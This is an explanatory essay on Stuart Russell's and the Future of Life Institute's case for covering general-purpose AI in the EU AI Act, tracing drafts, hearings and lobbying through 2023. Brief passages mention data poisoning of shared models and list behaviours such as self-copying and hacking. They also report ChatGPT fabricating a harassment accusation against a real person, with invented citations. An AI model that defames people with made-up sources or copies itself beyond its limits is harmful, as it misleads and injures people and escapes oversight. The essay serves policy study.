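# Stuart Russell's case for covering general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

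## The 2021 draft and the AI it left out

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023. The draft set duties for each AI system according to the use its maker intended. This suited a program that reads chest X-rays much better than it suited large language models, since one model can translate a contract, answer a patient's question or rank job applicants, and the company that trained it may have had none of these uses in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that regulators should check such systems at their source, before other companies build on them.

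Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Over the past decade he has researched how to keep AI under human control. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he asked how people can keep power "forever" over machines that will eventually become more powerful than they are. On the AI Act he often argued alongside the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston think tank with a branch in Brussels. He signed an open letter that FLI published in 2020. Its list of signatories gave his Berkeley post and his textbook but no position at FLI, though it identified the physicist Max Tegmark as an FLI co-founder. FLI's own papers are evidence of Russell's views only where he signed them.

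The phrase "general-purpose AI" has two meanings in this debate. One is AI "as capable as humans", as CNN (2023) put it when introducing an interview with Russell. Russell used the phrase in much the same way in his Senate testimony, where he wrote that large language models "do not in themselves constitute true, general-purpose AI". In Brussels, the phrase came to mean AI that can do many different tasks and go into many products, and the standard example is a language model.

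### How the draft sorted AI

The European Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend it. In Parliament, the text goes to a committee, and one member, the rapporteur, guides it to a vote. In the Council, officials from the member states work through it under the country holding the presidency, which rotates every six months. Once both bodies have a position, negotiators from all three institutions meet behind closed doors in a "trilogue", and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), the Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament did so in June 2023.

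Preparations for the draft had begun in 2018. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* describes long public consultations, a 52-person expert group and then, in 2020, a White Paper on which 1,250 groups and individuals commented. The White Paper already contained the central idea of the later draft. Under it, whether an application counted as high-risk depended on its sector and its intended use, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*.

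The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) put that idea into a draft law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a marked-up copy from November that year, keeps most of the wording. "Intended purpose" meant the use the provider intended, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the "provider" was the company that developed a system and put it on the market. The draft banned some uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed a longer list of uses as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, immigration and critical infrastructure, and providers could sell systems for these uses only if they met detailed safety requirements. A few other uses carried little more than a duty of openness.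 People had to know when they were talking to a machine, and anyone using AI to make a deepfake had to disclose it. The draft encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

The 2021 draft was modeled on product safety law. In *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards observes that the draft treated AI providers much like manufacturers of dishwashers or toys. A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, so it makes sense to give the manufacturer most of the duties. With AI, she argues, what later companies do with a system may matter as much as how the original provider built it.

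The draft's definition of AI covered language models, since it included software that uses machine learning to generate content, predictions or decisions. A European Parliament summary of the proposal calls the definition "future-proof". But language models fell outside the draft's duties, which depended on a system's intended purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, among the best language models of its day, had come out in June 2020, ten months before the draft, and had no intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute the mismatch to path dependence, because the Commission kept to the approach it had settled on in the White Paper.

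### A hiring tool under the draft

Suppose an American company trains a large language model and sells access through an interface. Customers send in text and get text back, but they don't get a copy of the model. A twelve-person firm in Lyon uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and sells the tool under its own name to a supermarket chain.

The Lyon firm states in its instructions that the tool is for screening applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and bears nearly all the duties. It has to meet the requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and run a quality management system. It must then assess its own product against the rules. Apart from products already under EU safety law, only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. The firm must also sign a declaration of conformity, affix the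 CE mark, enter the tool in an EU database and keep the paperwork for ten years. Once the tool is on sale, the firm has to monitor how it performs and report serious incidents.

Under the draft, the supermarket chain is a "user". It has to follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and keep certain records.

The American company's documentation describes drafting, translating and summarising, and does not mention hiring. Because none of the model's stated purposes is a listed use, it is not a high-risk system, and its maker has none of the Lyon firm's duties. If the company also ran a public chatbot, it would have to make clear to people that they were talking to a machine. Only a recital, part of the preamble, covers the American company's relationship with the Lyon firm, providing that suppliers of "pre-trained models" and other components "should cooperate, as appropriate" with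 the providers who build on them. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, so the Lyon firm would have little legal basis for demanding answers if the American company ignored its questions.

The draft required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be complete and free of errors. A progress report of 22 November 2021 (Council of the European Union, 2021) records the complaint that this requirement was almost impossible to meet in most cases. The Lyon firm would be responsible for data it had never seen. Edwards describes the same problem in a longer chain, in which an academic's algorithm passes through a start-up and a cloud provider to a government department. In that example, the system becomes high-risk only at the last step, and the department may lack the data, skills and legal right to change it.

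### What Russell had told the Commission

Before the Commission wrote the draft, Russell had urged it to consider more general AI. In June 2020, the month of GPT-3's release, he and more than a hundred others signed the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020). Most were academics, many at European universities, and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They argued mainly that AI will predictably advance, though how and how fast are hard to forecast, so the Commission should legislate for AI "in the forms it is likely to take", which would be "more capable, more flexible, more general". They added that laws sometimes "hold sway long after their intended lifespan".

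The 2020 letter may seem mild compared with Russell's later position. Its signatories backed "meaningful regulations of AI systems in high-risk application areas", which is roughly what the Commission went on to propose. They urged the Commission to resist lobbying for weaker rules and to consult experts about future capabilities, but they did not ask for duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Arguably, a law written with foresight would have needed such duties, and Russell made a case of that kind at a parliamentary hearing in March 2022.

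In his Senate testimony, Russell wrote that he had "provided extensive analysis to the early drafting team" and had since advised members of the European Parliament and spoken in committees. He did not date the analysis or describe its contents, and no public copy has come to light. He also wrote that large language models "were not on the legislative radar during the drafting phase". He may have warned about general-purpose systems without success, or he may have written about something else. He mentions working with EU officials on the definition of AI, which is a plausible subject for the analysis, though he does not connect the two. There is no particular reason to doubt that he advised the drafters, since he said so to a legislature, but his word is the only evidence and it does not show what he advised.

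### FLI's paper and Article 52a

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more specific once the draft was out. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, lists only the institute as author. A literature note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, groups its advice under three aims: to account for the full and future risks of AI, to better protect fundamental rights and to boost innovation in Europe. Under the first, FLI used the example of GPT-3, which had written sentences linking Muslims to "shooting, bombs, murder and violence".

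Stanford researchers had tested this bias by giving GPT-3 the opening of a joke, "Two Muslims walked into a…", and letting it continue. Science|Business reported that the continuation was violent two-thirds of the time, far more often than for Christians, Sikhs or Jews. FLI argued that such a flaw would spread to products built on the model. The Future of Life Institute (2022) later called it "a single failure mode that can affect many downstream AI applications", and warned that small companies would discover some of the effects only by experimenting. In the Lyon case, an applicant who mentions volunteering at a mosque might drop down the ranking for reasons nobody at the firm can see. The joke test does not prove that this would happen, because ranking applications is a different task from finishing a joke. A careful firm might also catch the problem, though it would have to find the fault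 in a part of its product that it did not make.

The Council went in the opposite direction. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency, issued a partial compromise text with a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. The text also amended the definition of "intended purpose" to specify that these systems have none. Anyone who sold or used one under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built one into a regulated product, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The article applied equally to open-source systems. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope.

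This turned a gap into an explicit exemption for the American company in the example and changed little for the Lyon firm. It made the clearest difference to an employer that skipped the Lyon firm and pasted applications straight into the language model. Under the April draft that employer might have counted as a user, but now it would be the provider of a high-risk system. Edwards welcomed that clarification and objected to the rest. She wrote that the company using the model still had no right to see the training data or demand changes, while the text exempted suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had the data, the models and the money to test them.

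The presidency's reason, given in the Council of the European Union's progress report, was that the original maker of a general-purpose system sometimes has little or no influence over whether a product containing it complies. This fairly describes the American company's position, since it cannot ensure that a supermarket's recruiters review the tool's rankings properly. Edwards's complaint is that downstream firms face the same problem, as the Lyon firm cannot repair a bias in someone else's training data. Together, these points favour dividing the duties according to who can carry them out, but Article 52a left nearly all of them with the downstream firm.

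The recital's exemption also reached well beyond language models, because it defined general-purpose systems broadly, by functions such as image and speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. The Council kept much of that list in its 2022 definition. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) thought the 2022 definition might be broad enough to include even linear regression, a basic statistical method. (Uuk and Gutierrez worked at FLI.)

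FLI's US policy director, Jared Brown, made two criticisms of the November text to Science|Business. He said that a company could stay outside the Act by declaring no purpose for its model, and that the rules would move the burden from American and Chinese technology giants to the European start-ups building on their models. The second argument had some support in the Council, where telecoms ministers had asked in October for rules that would not burden small firms too heavily. FLI wanted the law to class foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as high-risk from the outset.

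A Commission spokesman defended the draft, saying it looked at "intended use" rather than "the technology as such". Where a use was high-risk, he said, the underlying technology would also come under strict scrutiny, and the Commission could add new uses to the list. In the hiring example, that scrutiny would have to go through the Lyon firm. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned about foundation models, also thought the EU was right to begin with applications. He argued that a particular self-driving car is easier to judge than a model in the abstract, and that "we don't yet even know how to evaluate" foundation models. In 2021 this was a serious objection to FLI's demand, since a safety requirement does little if nobody can test for it. It also counted against Article 52a, because if Stanford could not evaluate such a model, a twelve-person firm with no access to its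 internals probably could not either.

In May 2022, France, which held the next presidency, proposed deleting the exemption in Article 52a and placing some of the Act's duties on general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

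## The case put to the European Parliament in 2022

Two committees of the European Parliament held a three-hour hearing on the AI Act in Brussels on 21 March 2022, two months before the French proposal. The internal market and consumer protection committee and the civil liberties committee shared responsibility for the text, and their rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, both spoke. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish version of the minutes, lists seven invited speakers: Russell, a Berkeley professor; Max Tegmark, president of FLI; Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation; Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies; Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi; Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association; and Kilian Gross, representing the Commission.

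The minutes do not record what anyone said, but two short accounts report Russell's remarks. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, Russell told the committees that many AI researchers found the exemption of general-purpose systems, in the Brussels sense of the term, "puzzling". He said it made sense to assess "their accuracy, fairness etc., at the source", meaning the large vendor, rather than at the many, presumably smaller, European companies that build the systems into products. Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems*, which draws on a report by Science|Business, adds his reason, which is that the vendors have the data and design information an assessment needs and the smaller companies do not. FLI was reporting on its own campaign, and Science Times wrongly attributes GPT-3 to Google, but the two accounts agree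 on the substance of what Russell said.

Jones describes "broad agreement" among the experts. Renda did object that the draft assumed "one AI system, one type of risk, one user", and Tudorache said he wanted as few exclusions as possible. But Jones quotes neither Klingholz nor Gross, the two speakers most likely to disagree. Jones also presents Chander as agreeing with Russell, but she asked for a different check, at the opposite end of the supply chain. She wanted organisations that deploy high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before each use and publish the result.

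### The argument for checking at the source

Russell's reported remarks are brief. Together with what FLI published around the same time, they give this argument:

1. The vendor of a general-purpose system holds the data and design information needed to assess it, and the companies that build on it do not.
2. A flaw in the system passes into every product built on it.
3. One assessment by the vendor costs less than many assessments by its customers.
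4. The duty to assess should therefore fall on the vendor.

Russell himself made the claim about information. He implied the claim about cost when he contrasted one large vendor with many small firms, and FLI made it explicit. The claim about flaws comes from FLI.

Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) tests the claim about information on a recruitment case much like the Lyon firm's. Company A trains company B's language model further on writing samples from earlier job applicants, then uses it to summarise samples from new ones. Like the Lyon firm, A cannot see inside the model, and B may treat the details as trade secrets. But B probably does not know how A uses the model and has never seen A's extra training data, so it can neither test the summaries under realistic conditions nor work out how a recruiter should check them. Mozilla concluded that neither company could meet all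 the requirements alone.

Russell was right about who can examine the model, but a hiring tool is more than the model inside it. This affects both accuracy and fairness, the properties he named. A language model has no single accuracy, because it may translate German well but summarise essays badly, so the result depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Fairness depends even more on how the model is used. A vendor can discover that its model associates Muslims with violence, but not whether a particular employer rejects Muslim applicants as a result, since that also depends on the instructions, any further training, the applicants and how far recruiters trust the output.

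Vendors may also fail to understand their own systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3, which unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. FLI offered this as a reason to regulate. It also suggests that a single check before sale might not catch everything, and FLI asked for further checks afterwards.

The claim that flaws spread from a model to the products built on it is mostly right, though the same flaw can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Jared Brown of FLI told Science Business that a model that can't gauge the limits of its knowledge does little harm when it recommends a film but could do great harm when it prescribes drugs. Security flaws are a stronger reason to check the original model. Attackers can plant text online hoping it ends up in a model's training data, a technique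 called data poisoning. Sébastien Krier, a policy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that a model shared by many products gives attackers "one point of attack". A company building on the model would be unlikely to find such tampering by itself.

The claim about cost depends on how many high-risk products share a model. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the technology trade association DigitalEurope, told Williams in *Inside Europe’s fight for ethical AI* that some estimates put compliance at €100,000 to €300,000 for one piece of AI software. Suppose, for illustration, that €50,000 of this is spent examining the underlying model, and that a thorough examination by the vendor costs €5 million. The vendor's examination then costs less overall once more than a hundred high-risk products rely on it. FLI wrote in May 2022 that one language system could support several hundred applications, but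 its examples included chatbots and ad generators, most of which would not be high-risk. On cost alone, the case was uncertain in 2022. However, the comparison assumes that customers could examine the model if they paid enough. They cannot if the vendor keeps its data and design secret, so the model would not be properly checked unless the vendor did it.

The argument therefore supports requiring the vendor to assess the model, but not exempting downstream companies from assessing their own products. Russell does not ask for such an exemption in either account of the hearing.

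Two other speakers offered comparisons. Science Times reports that Tegmark compared a European company building on a general-purpose model to an aircraft manufacturer that buys an engine, may not look inside it and bears all the liability if the plane crashes. The comparison shows how a company can be responsible for something it lacks information about, but an engine, unlike a general-purpose model, has one job that its maker can test it for. Muller's comparison with chemicals is closer. She said a manufacturer may not know what people will do with a chemical, but "that doesn't mean that you cannot be held liable". ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* reports that she also pointed to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, for inspiration. Her comparison is weakest on testing. A laboratory can measure whether a substance is toxic before anyone has found a use for it, whereas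 Percy Liang had warned months earlier that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate foundation models.

### FLI's four articles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted legal text based on the argument in the same month as the hearing. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) and its May paper propose the same four articles. FLI published both under its own name, without Russell's.

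An addition to Article 3 defined a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition, with multiple intended and unintended purposes. FLI explained that a system for spotting skin cancer or one for spotting potholes has a single purpose, while a system that can do both has two. It did not say how many purposes make a system general. The definition depended on what a system can do, so a vendor could not avoid it by leaving uses unstated.

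Article 4a would have required the vendor's system to meet Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which was also Tegmark's main demand at the hearing. The system would have to meet the other requirements for high-risk systems only "to the fullest extent possible", which allows for things a vendor cannot know. The vendor would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to companies further down the supply chain, check regularly for new risks and register the system in an EU database. Russell had named fairness alongside accuracy, but the draft dealt with bias mainly in its rules on data, outside Article 15, so fairness came largely under the weaker wording.

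Under Article 4b, an independent assessor would examine the vendor's technical documentation and quality management before the system went on sale. The Commission's draft was less strict with the Lyon firm, which could assess its own hiring tool. The difference is defensible, since hundreds of products might depend on one model. Given Liang's warning, though, FLI went too far in writing that outside assessment would "guarantee" to European users that these systems were accurate and robust.

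Under Article 4c, a company that adapted a system for a regulated use would become "one of the providers", alongside the original developer. FLI was less consistent on this point elsewhere. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022) quotes an article from that same May by Kris Shrishak and FLI's Risto Uuk, which said that companies using these systems for specific applications should count as "users". Read literally, that would have left the Lyon firm with a user's light duties, although only that firm knew how its tool ranked people.

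### Objections from industry and open-source developers

Industry groups wanted the Act's duties to stay tied to high-risk uses. On 27 September, ten associations led by BSA, which represents business software companies, urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). They said the proposals would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. Bonefeld-Dahl had made a similar point about the French text. She said that most companies using these systems would not use them for anything high-risk, and that a vendor cannot easily control what its customers do.

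They had a point, because the French text covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way, and almost any capable language model may be used to screen job applicants. But leaving every duty with the company that does the screening brings back the Lyon firm's problem. Williams reports that Google suggested vendors should supply their customers with information and have no further obligations. That would help the Lyon firm find a bias but would not oblige anyone to fix it.

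The open-source objection concerned models that anyone can download and use for free. Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) warned that the Council's approach would discourage developers from releasing these models by exposing them to legal liability. A company whose product failed might sue the people who had built the underlying model. With fewer open models, large technology companies would gain power and there would be less public research into how such systems go wrong. One model the rules could have affected was Bloom, which worked in 46 languages and had been built by more than 900 researchers using a French government supercomputer.

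The Council's text offered open-source developers two exemptions, and Brookings found both inadequate. The first covered models used only for research, but open-source developers mostly want people to use what they build. The second covered developers who banned risky uses and prevented misuse, but nobody can prevent misuse once strangers have copies of the model.

Russell argues for checking at the source because only the vendor has the necessary information, but this argument is weaker when a developer publishes that information. Mozilla proposed exempting models that developers release openly, do not sell as a commercial service and document well enough for others to comply. Even with this exemption, a twelve-person firm may lack the skill to use the documentation, and a flaw in an open model spreads as easily as one in a closed model. For closed models, Brookings acknowledged that access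 through an interface alone creates "real challenges" for companies that have to meet the Act's requirements.

### The French proposal and the Council's position

The French presidency had already adopted part of the argument. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with three new articles. General-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have to meet the draft's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where those requirements mentioned a system's intended purpose, the vendor was to take this to mean its "possible use" as a high-risk system. This closed the gap that had left language models outside the 2021 draft.

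But France's proposal required much less than FLI's. Vendors would assess themselves, and small and medium-sized companies would be exempt. A vendor could also avoid the new duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Vendors would have to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply, though the text protected trade secrets. Lilian Edwards thought the proposal was a big improvement, but told Williams that this protection "could pretty much render this duty non-existent". Benifei, the rapporteur, also welcomed the change but wanted general-purpose systems to meet all of the Act's requirements.

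*FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the news under the headline "France backs major FLI position". FLI had called for such a change since 2021 and had just held a workshop with Edwards for parliamentary assistants. But the assistants worked for Parliament, while the French text came from the Council. Williams attributes the reversal to a wider backlash against the Slovenian text. Russell's testimony may have contributed, but no document shows that it did.

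The Czech presidency, which followed, weakened the French text. The Council of the European Union's draft of 23 September 2022 no longer applied the requirements directly. Instead, the Commission would specify how they applied in an "implementing act", a set of detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law without a vote in Parliament. The Commission would first have to study the likely impact and take technical feasibility into account. National governments would "keep the final say", according to the Council's note on its final text, which ministers adopted as their position on 6 December.

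Delay had some merit because the methods for testing these models were still immature, but it displeased people on both sides. Mozilla had warned in November that the Commission might weaken the obligations away from public scrutiny, under pressure from the companies with the largest lobbying budgets. It also objected that vendors could still exempt themselves by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. Bitkom (2022), whose representative had spoken at the same hearing as Russell, thought that a question with such consequences for companies should be settled in the legislative process. Under the Council's text, a vendor would not learn which requirements its model had to meet, or how, until the Commission issued the implementing act.

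## From ChatGPT to the December 2023 agreement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before EU ministers adopted the Council's position on the AI Act. Until then, the debate about general-purpose AI had mainly been about how a developer and the companies building on its model should share the work of compliance. ChatGPT often involved no second company, because OpenAI trained the model, ran the chatbot and offered it directly to the public. Russell was soon speaking of hundreds of millions of users. CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), a law firm's guide to the Act, attributes the EU's change of approach to the success of such tools.

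In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that asked developers to stop work on more advanced AI for six months. Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He explained why a few weeks later in an interview for a World Economic Forum podcast, which was released in August. He said some people had mistaken the letter for a call to ban AI research. He read it as asking companies to hold back still more powerful models so that "regulation can catch up", because the technology was moving fast and governments tend to move slowly. Six months would not have been enough for the EU, whose negotiators took nearly nine to agree on a text, and the duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025.

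### Models or applications

The interviewer asked Russell if he sympathised with the view that governments should regulate only the applications of models, not the models themselves. "I have some sympathy," he replied. People can misuse any technology, he said, and nobody would blame the maker of a pocket calculator if someone used it to work out the lethal dose of a biological weapon. But a language model can output a racial slur or a false accusation, while a calculator outputs only a number. He described a user who had asked ChatGPT for documented cases of sexual harassment at universities. It invented an incident, named a real person as the offender and cited newspaper articles that did not exist.

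Russell blamed the design of language models. They are trained to produce plausible words, and a made-up citation is plausible. Developers try to correct this by having people rate the answers, which he compared to saying "bad dog" and hoping the dog improves.

The harassment example shows that a user can do nothing wrong and still get a harmful answer. It is weaker evidence that the law should cover models, because ChatGPT is also an application, and the EU could have added chatbots to its list of high-risk uses. Russell's explanation of the fault is a better argument for covering models, because if the fault comes from training, a company that builds on the model can filter or check the answers but cannot remove the cause. FLI had argued much the same about bias in 2021, but it was mainly concerned then with small firms that inherit the problem, while Russell was now talking about harm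 to the public.

Russell still wanted rules on particular uses. The law does not let unlicensed people give medical advice, so he would fine the deployer of a chatbot that gave such advice directly to patients. His response to companies that found this hard to prevent was "well, tough". He thought a voluntary code would fail here because companies could make money by ignoring it. Beyond that, he was "not yet ready" to list the rules governments should adopt, but his first choice was a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, which the Commission's 2021 draft already contained.

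A group with different concerns reached a similar view of general-purpose AI that April. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), which more than 50 organisations and individuals signed, argued from harms that existing models had already caused. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, the brief held that developers must deal with these risks because they pass to many companies and products downstream. It also opposed letting developers escape their duties with a disclaimer, which the Council's text allowed. Someone who finds Russell's fears about losing control of AI far-fetched could still accept this argument. Researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate these models, and the brief warned that a law endorsing narrow evaluation methods could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise".

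### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The Council had left the details to the Commission, but Parliament wrote duties for foundation models into the Act itself. These duties applied regardless of how a model was used.

Many of the requirements concerned disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* lists what a provider would have to document, including the model's data sources, capabilities and limitations, the resources used to train it, and its results on benchmarks and other tests. The provider would also have to describe foreseeable risks and what it had done about them. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, notes in its proposal for a compromise that a provider that could not reduce a risk would have to explain why. Lincoln Daily News reported that systems like ChatGPT would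 also have to disclose AI-generated content, help people recognise deepfakes and include safeguards against illegal content.

This would have helped the Lyon firm, which would have known the model's main weaknesses before using it to rank applicants and could have chosen a different model. The firm would still have had to test the rankings itself.

On 30 June, executives from companies including the Spanish telecoms group Cellnex and the French software firm Mirakl signed the *Open Letter EU AI Act*, as did Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Meta. They objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models regardless of their use, and asked for a "proportionate" law that would help Europe compete.

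Open-source developers complained that Parliament had made no concession to them on foundation models. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) says that independent developers could not have met the obligations. In July, Open Future, GitHub, Hugging Face and others proposed basic duties for every foundation model and heavier ones only for models that well-resourced organisations deploy at scale. This was an early version of the tiered approach that Spain put forward in autumn 2023, while it held the Council presidency.

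### What Russell told the US Senate

Russell set out his fullest case in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July. He argued that the same rule applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches, with the provider having to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

This went well beyond what he had reportedly told the European Parliament in 2022, which was that the vendor was the right company to assess a general-purpose system. That argument left open what should happen if the vendor could not do it either. Percy Liang had argued for beginning with applications because researchers knew too little about how to test foundation models. Russell agreed that they knew too little, calling the internals of these systems "largely impossible to understand", but concluded that a system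 should stay off the market if nobody can show that it is safe.

It is difficult to decide what "safe" means. Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a criterion that would exclude only the systems posing an existential risk. He proposed naming some unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, or defaming real people. Under his proposal, a system that did any of these things would have to leave the market immediately, and regulators might also fine its provider. He added that a system could pass tests for all these behaviours and still be dangerous.

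Taken literally, the rule on defamation would have removed ChatGPT from the market, since by Russell's account it had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery. In the World Economic Forum interview, he said that Chinese rules requiring true output would force companies to withdraw their language models, which would otherwise break the law "every two seconds". He seems to have accepted that consequence. A less drastic rule could follow the regulation of medicines, which Russell himself used as a comparison. Regulators approve many drugs with known side effects because the benefits are greater, and they could similarly limit how often a chatbot defames people without requiring that it never does.

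Russell also wanted governments to license providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be a heavy burden, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Neither measure depends on a system's intended purpose, the criterion that left language models out of the 2021 draft.

He was advising American senators, not proposing amendments to the AI Act, and he used the Act as evidence for a US agency with the power to make rules. He wrote that the EU had been forced to create "an entirely new section" of its law for language models, and that some member states wanted to rewrite the definition of AI as well. Parliament had also added an EU-wide AI Office. In its proposals for the trilogue that month, the Future of Life Institute (2023) supported such an office and said it should consult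 outside groups and talk to providers about planned releases of more advanced systems.

Russell's testimony is less precise about how existing models compared with the draft law. He cited a study by Stanford researchers as finding that all the major language models "fail the EU requirements for high-stakes applications". This wording does not distinguish between two sets of rules in Parliament's text. The requirements for high-risk systems applied to products such as hiring tools, while foundation models had their own duties, which applied regardless of how the models were used. A model's failure to meet the foundation-model duties would not show that products built on it failed the high-risk requirements.

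Russell took an even stricter line at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. He agreed with Yoshua Bengio that developers should demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems, and said that those who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A ban on building would cover models that are never released, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates products on the market.

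In October he co-wrote a paper with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others on managing extreme risks from AI. He told TIME that governments had now "understood that there are real risks". In BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023), he rejected the complaint that regulation stifles innovation and again compared AI companies with sandwich shops.

### France, Germany and Italy change course

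France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest member states, took that complaint more seriously. At a meeting of a Council working group on 9 November, they opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* calls their opposition a sudden U-turn. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Supporters called this "mandatory self-regulation", which Open Future dismissed as an oxymoron.

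Part of the case against strict rules was economic. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies trying to compete with OpenAI, and both feared that such rules would hold them back. The German industry association Bitkom warned that Europe could drive AI companies and experts abroad.

Industry groups also argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Bitkom said that a model's size did not indicate its risk, and that a provider could not foresee and fully prevent the effects of every application. DigitalEurope (2023) said nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". It wanted companies to share information and agree among themselves who was responsible for what.

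The economic argument depends on whether a European company builds models or uses them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha built models, but far more companies would use them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which FLI said represented 45,000 firms, wanted rules for foundation models because its members would otherwise carry the burden. Letting companies divide the responsibility by contract, as DigitalEurope suggested, would help these members little because foundation model providers often have the stronger bargaining position, as Stanford CRFM observed. The Lyon firm could ask OpenAI to accept liability for bias, but it would probably have to accept OpenAI's standard terms.

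Basic disclosure did not look expensive either. Stanford CRFM estimated the extra cost of each item and judged most of these costs "minimal", because developers already had the information. It expected describing the data and the risks to cost somewhat more. These estimates were informal and left out the cost of lawyers, and the centre could not estimate the cost of the heavier duties it proposed for high-impact models. A small developer therefore had more reason to worry about those duties than about basic disclosure, if its models ever became high-impact.

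The objection about measurement was stronger. To impose heavier duties on the most dangerous models, lawmakers had to identify them, and in November 2023 they had no good way to do that.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the three governments under its own name. Those who argued that only uses matter had also compared AI to a hammer, whose design cannot stop anyone from hitting people with it. FLI replied that few other products can give people instructions for making weapons or spreading pathogens. It also pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. This was good evidence against a code with no legal force, though a code backed by penalties would have been harder to dismiss. In its campaign newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act*, FLI blamed two years of lobbying, chiefly by American technology companies.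 The newsletter recommended one opinion piece by FLI's Risto Uuk and Jaan Tallinn and another by the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, but none by Russell. He made his own case in 2023 in testimony, interviews and joint letters.

### The two open letters

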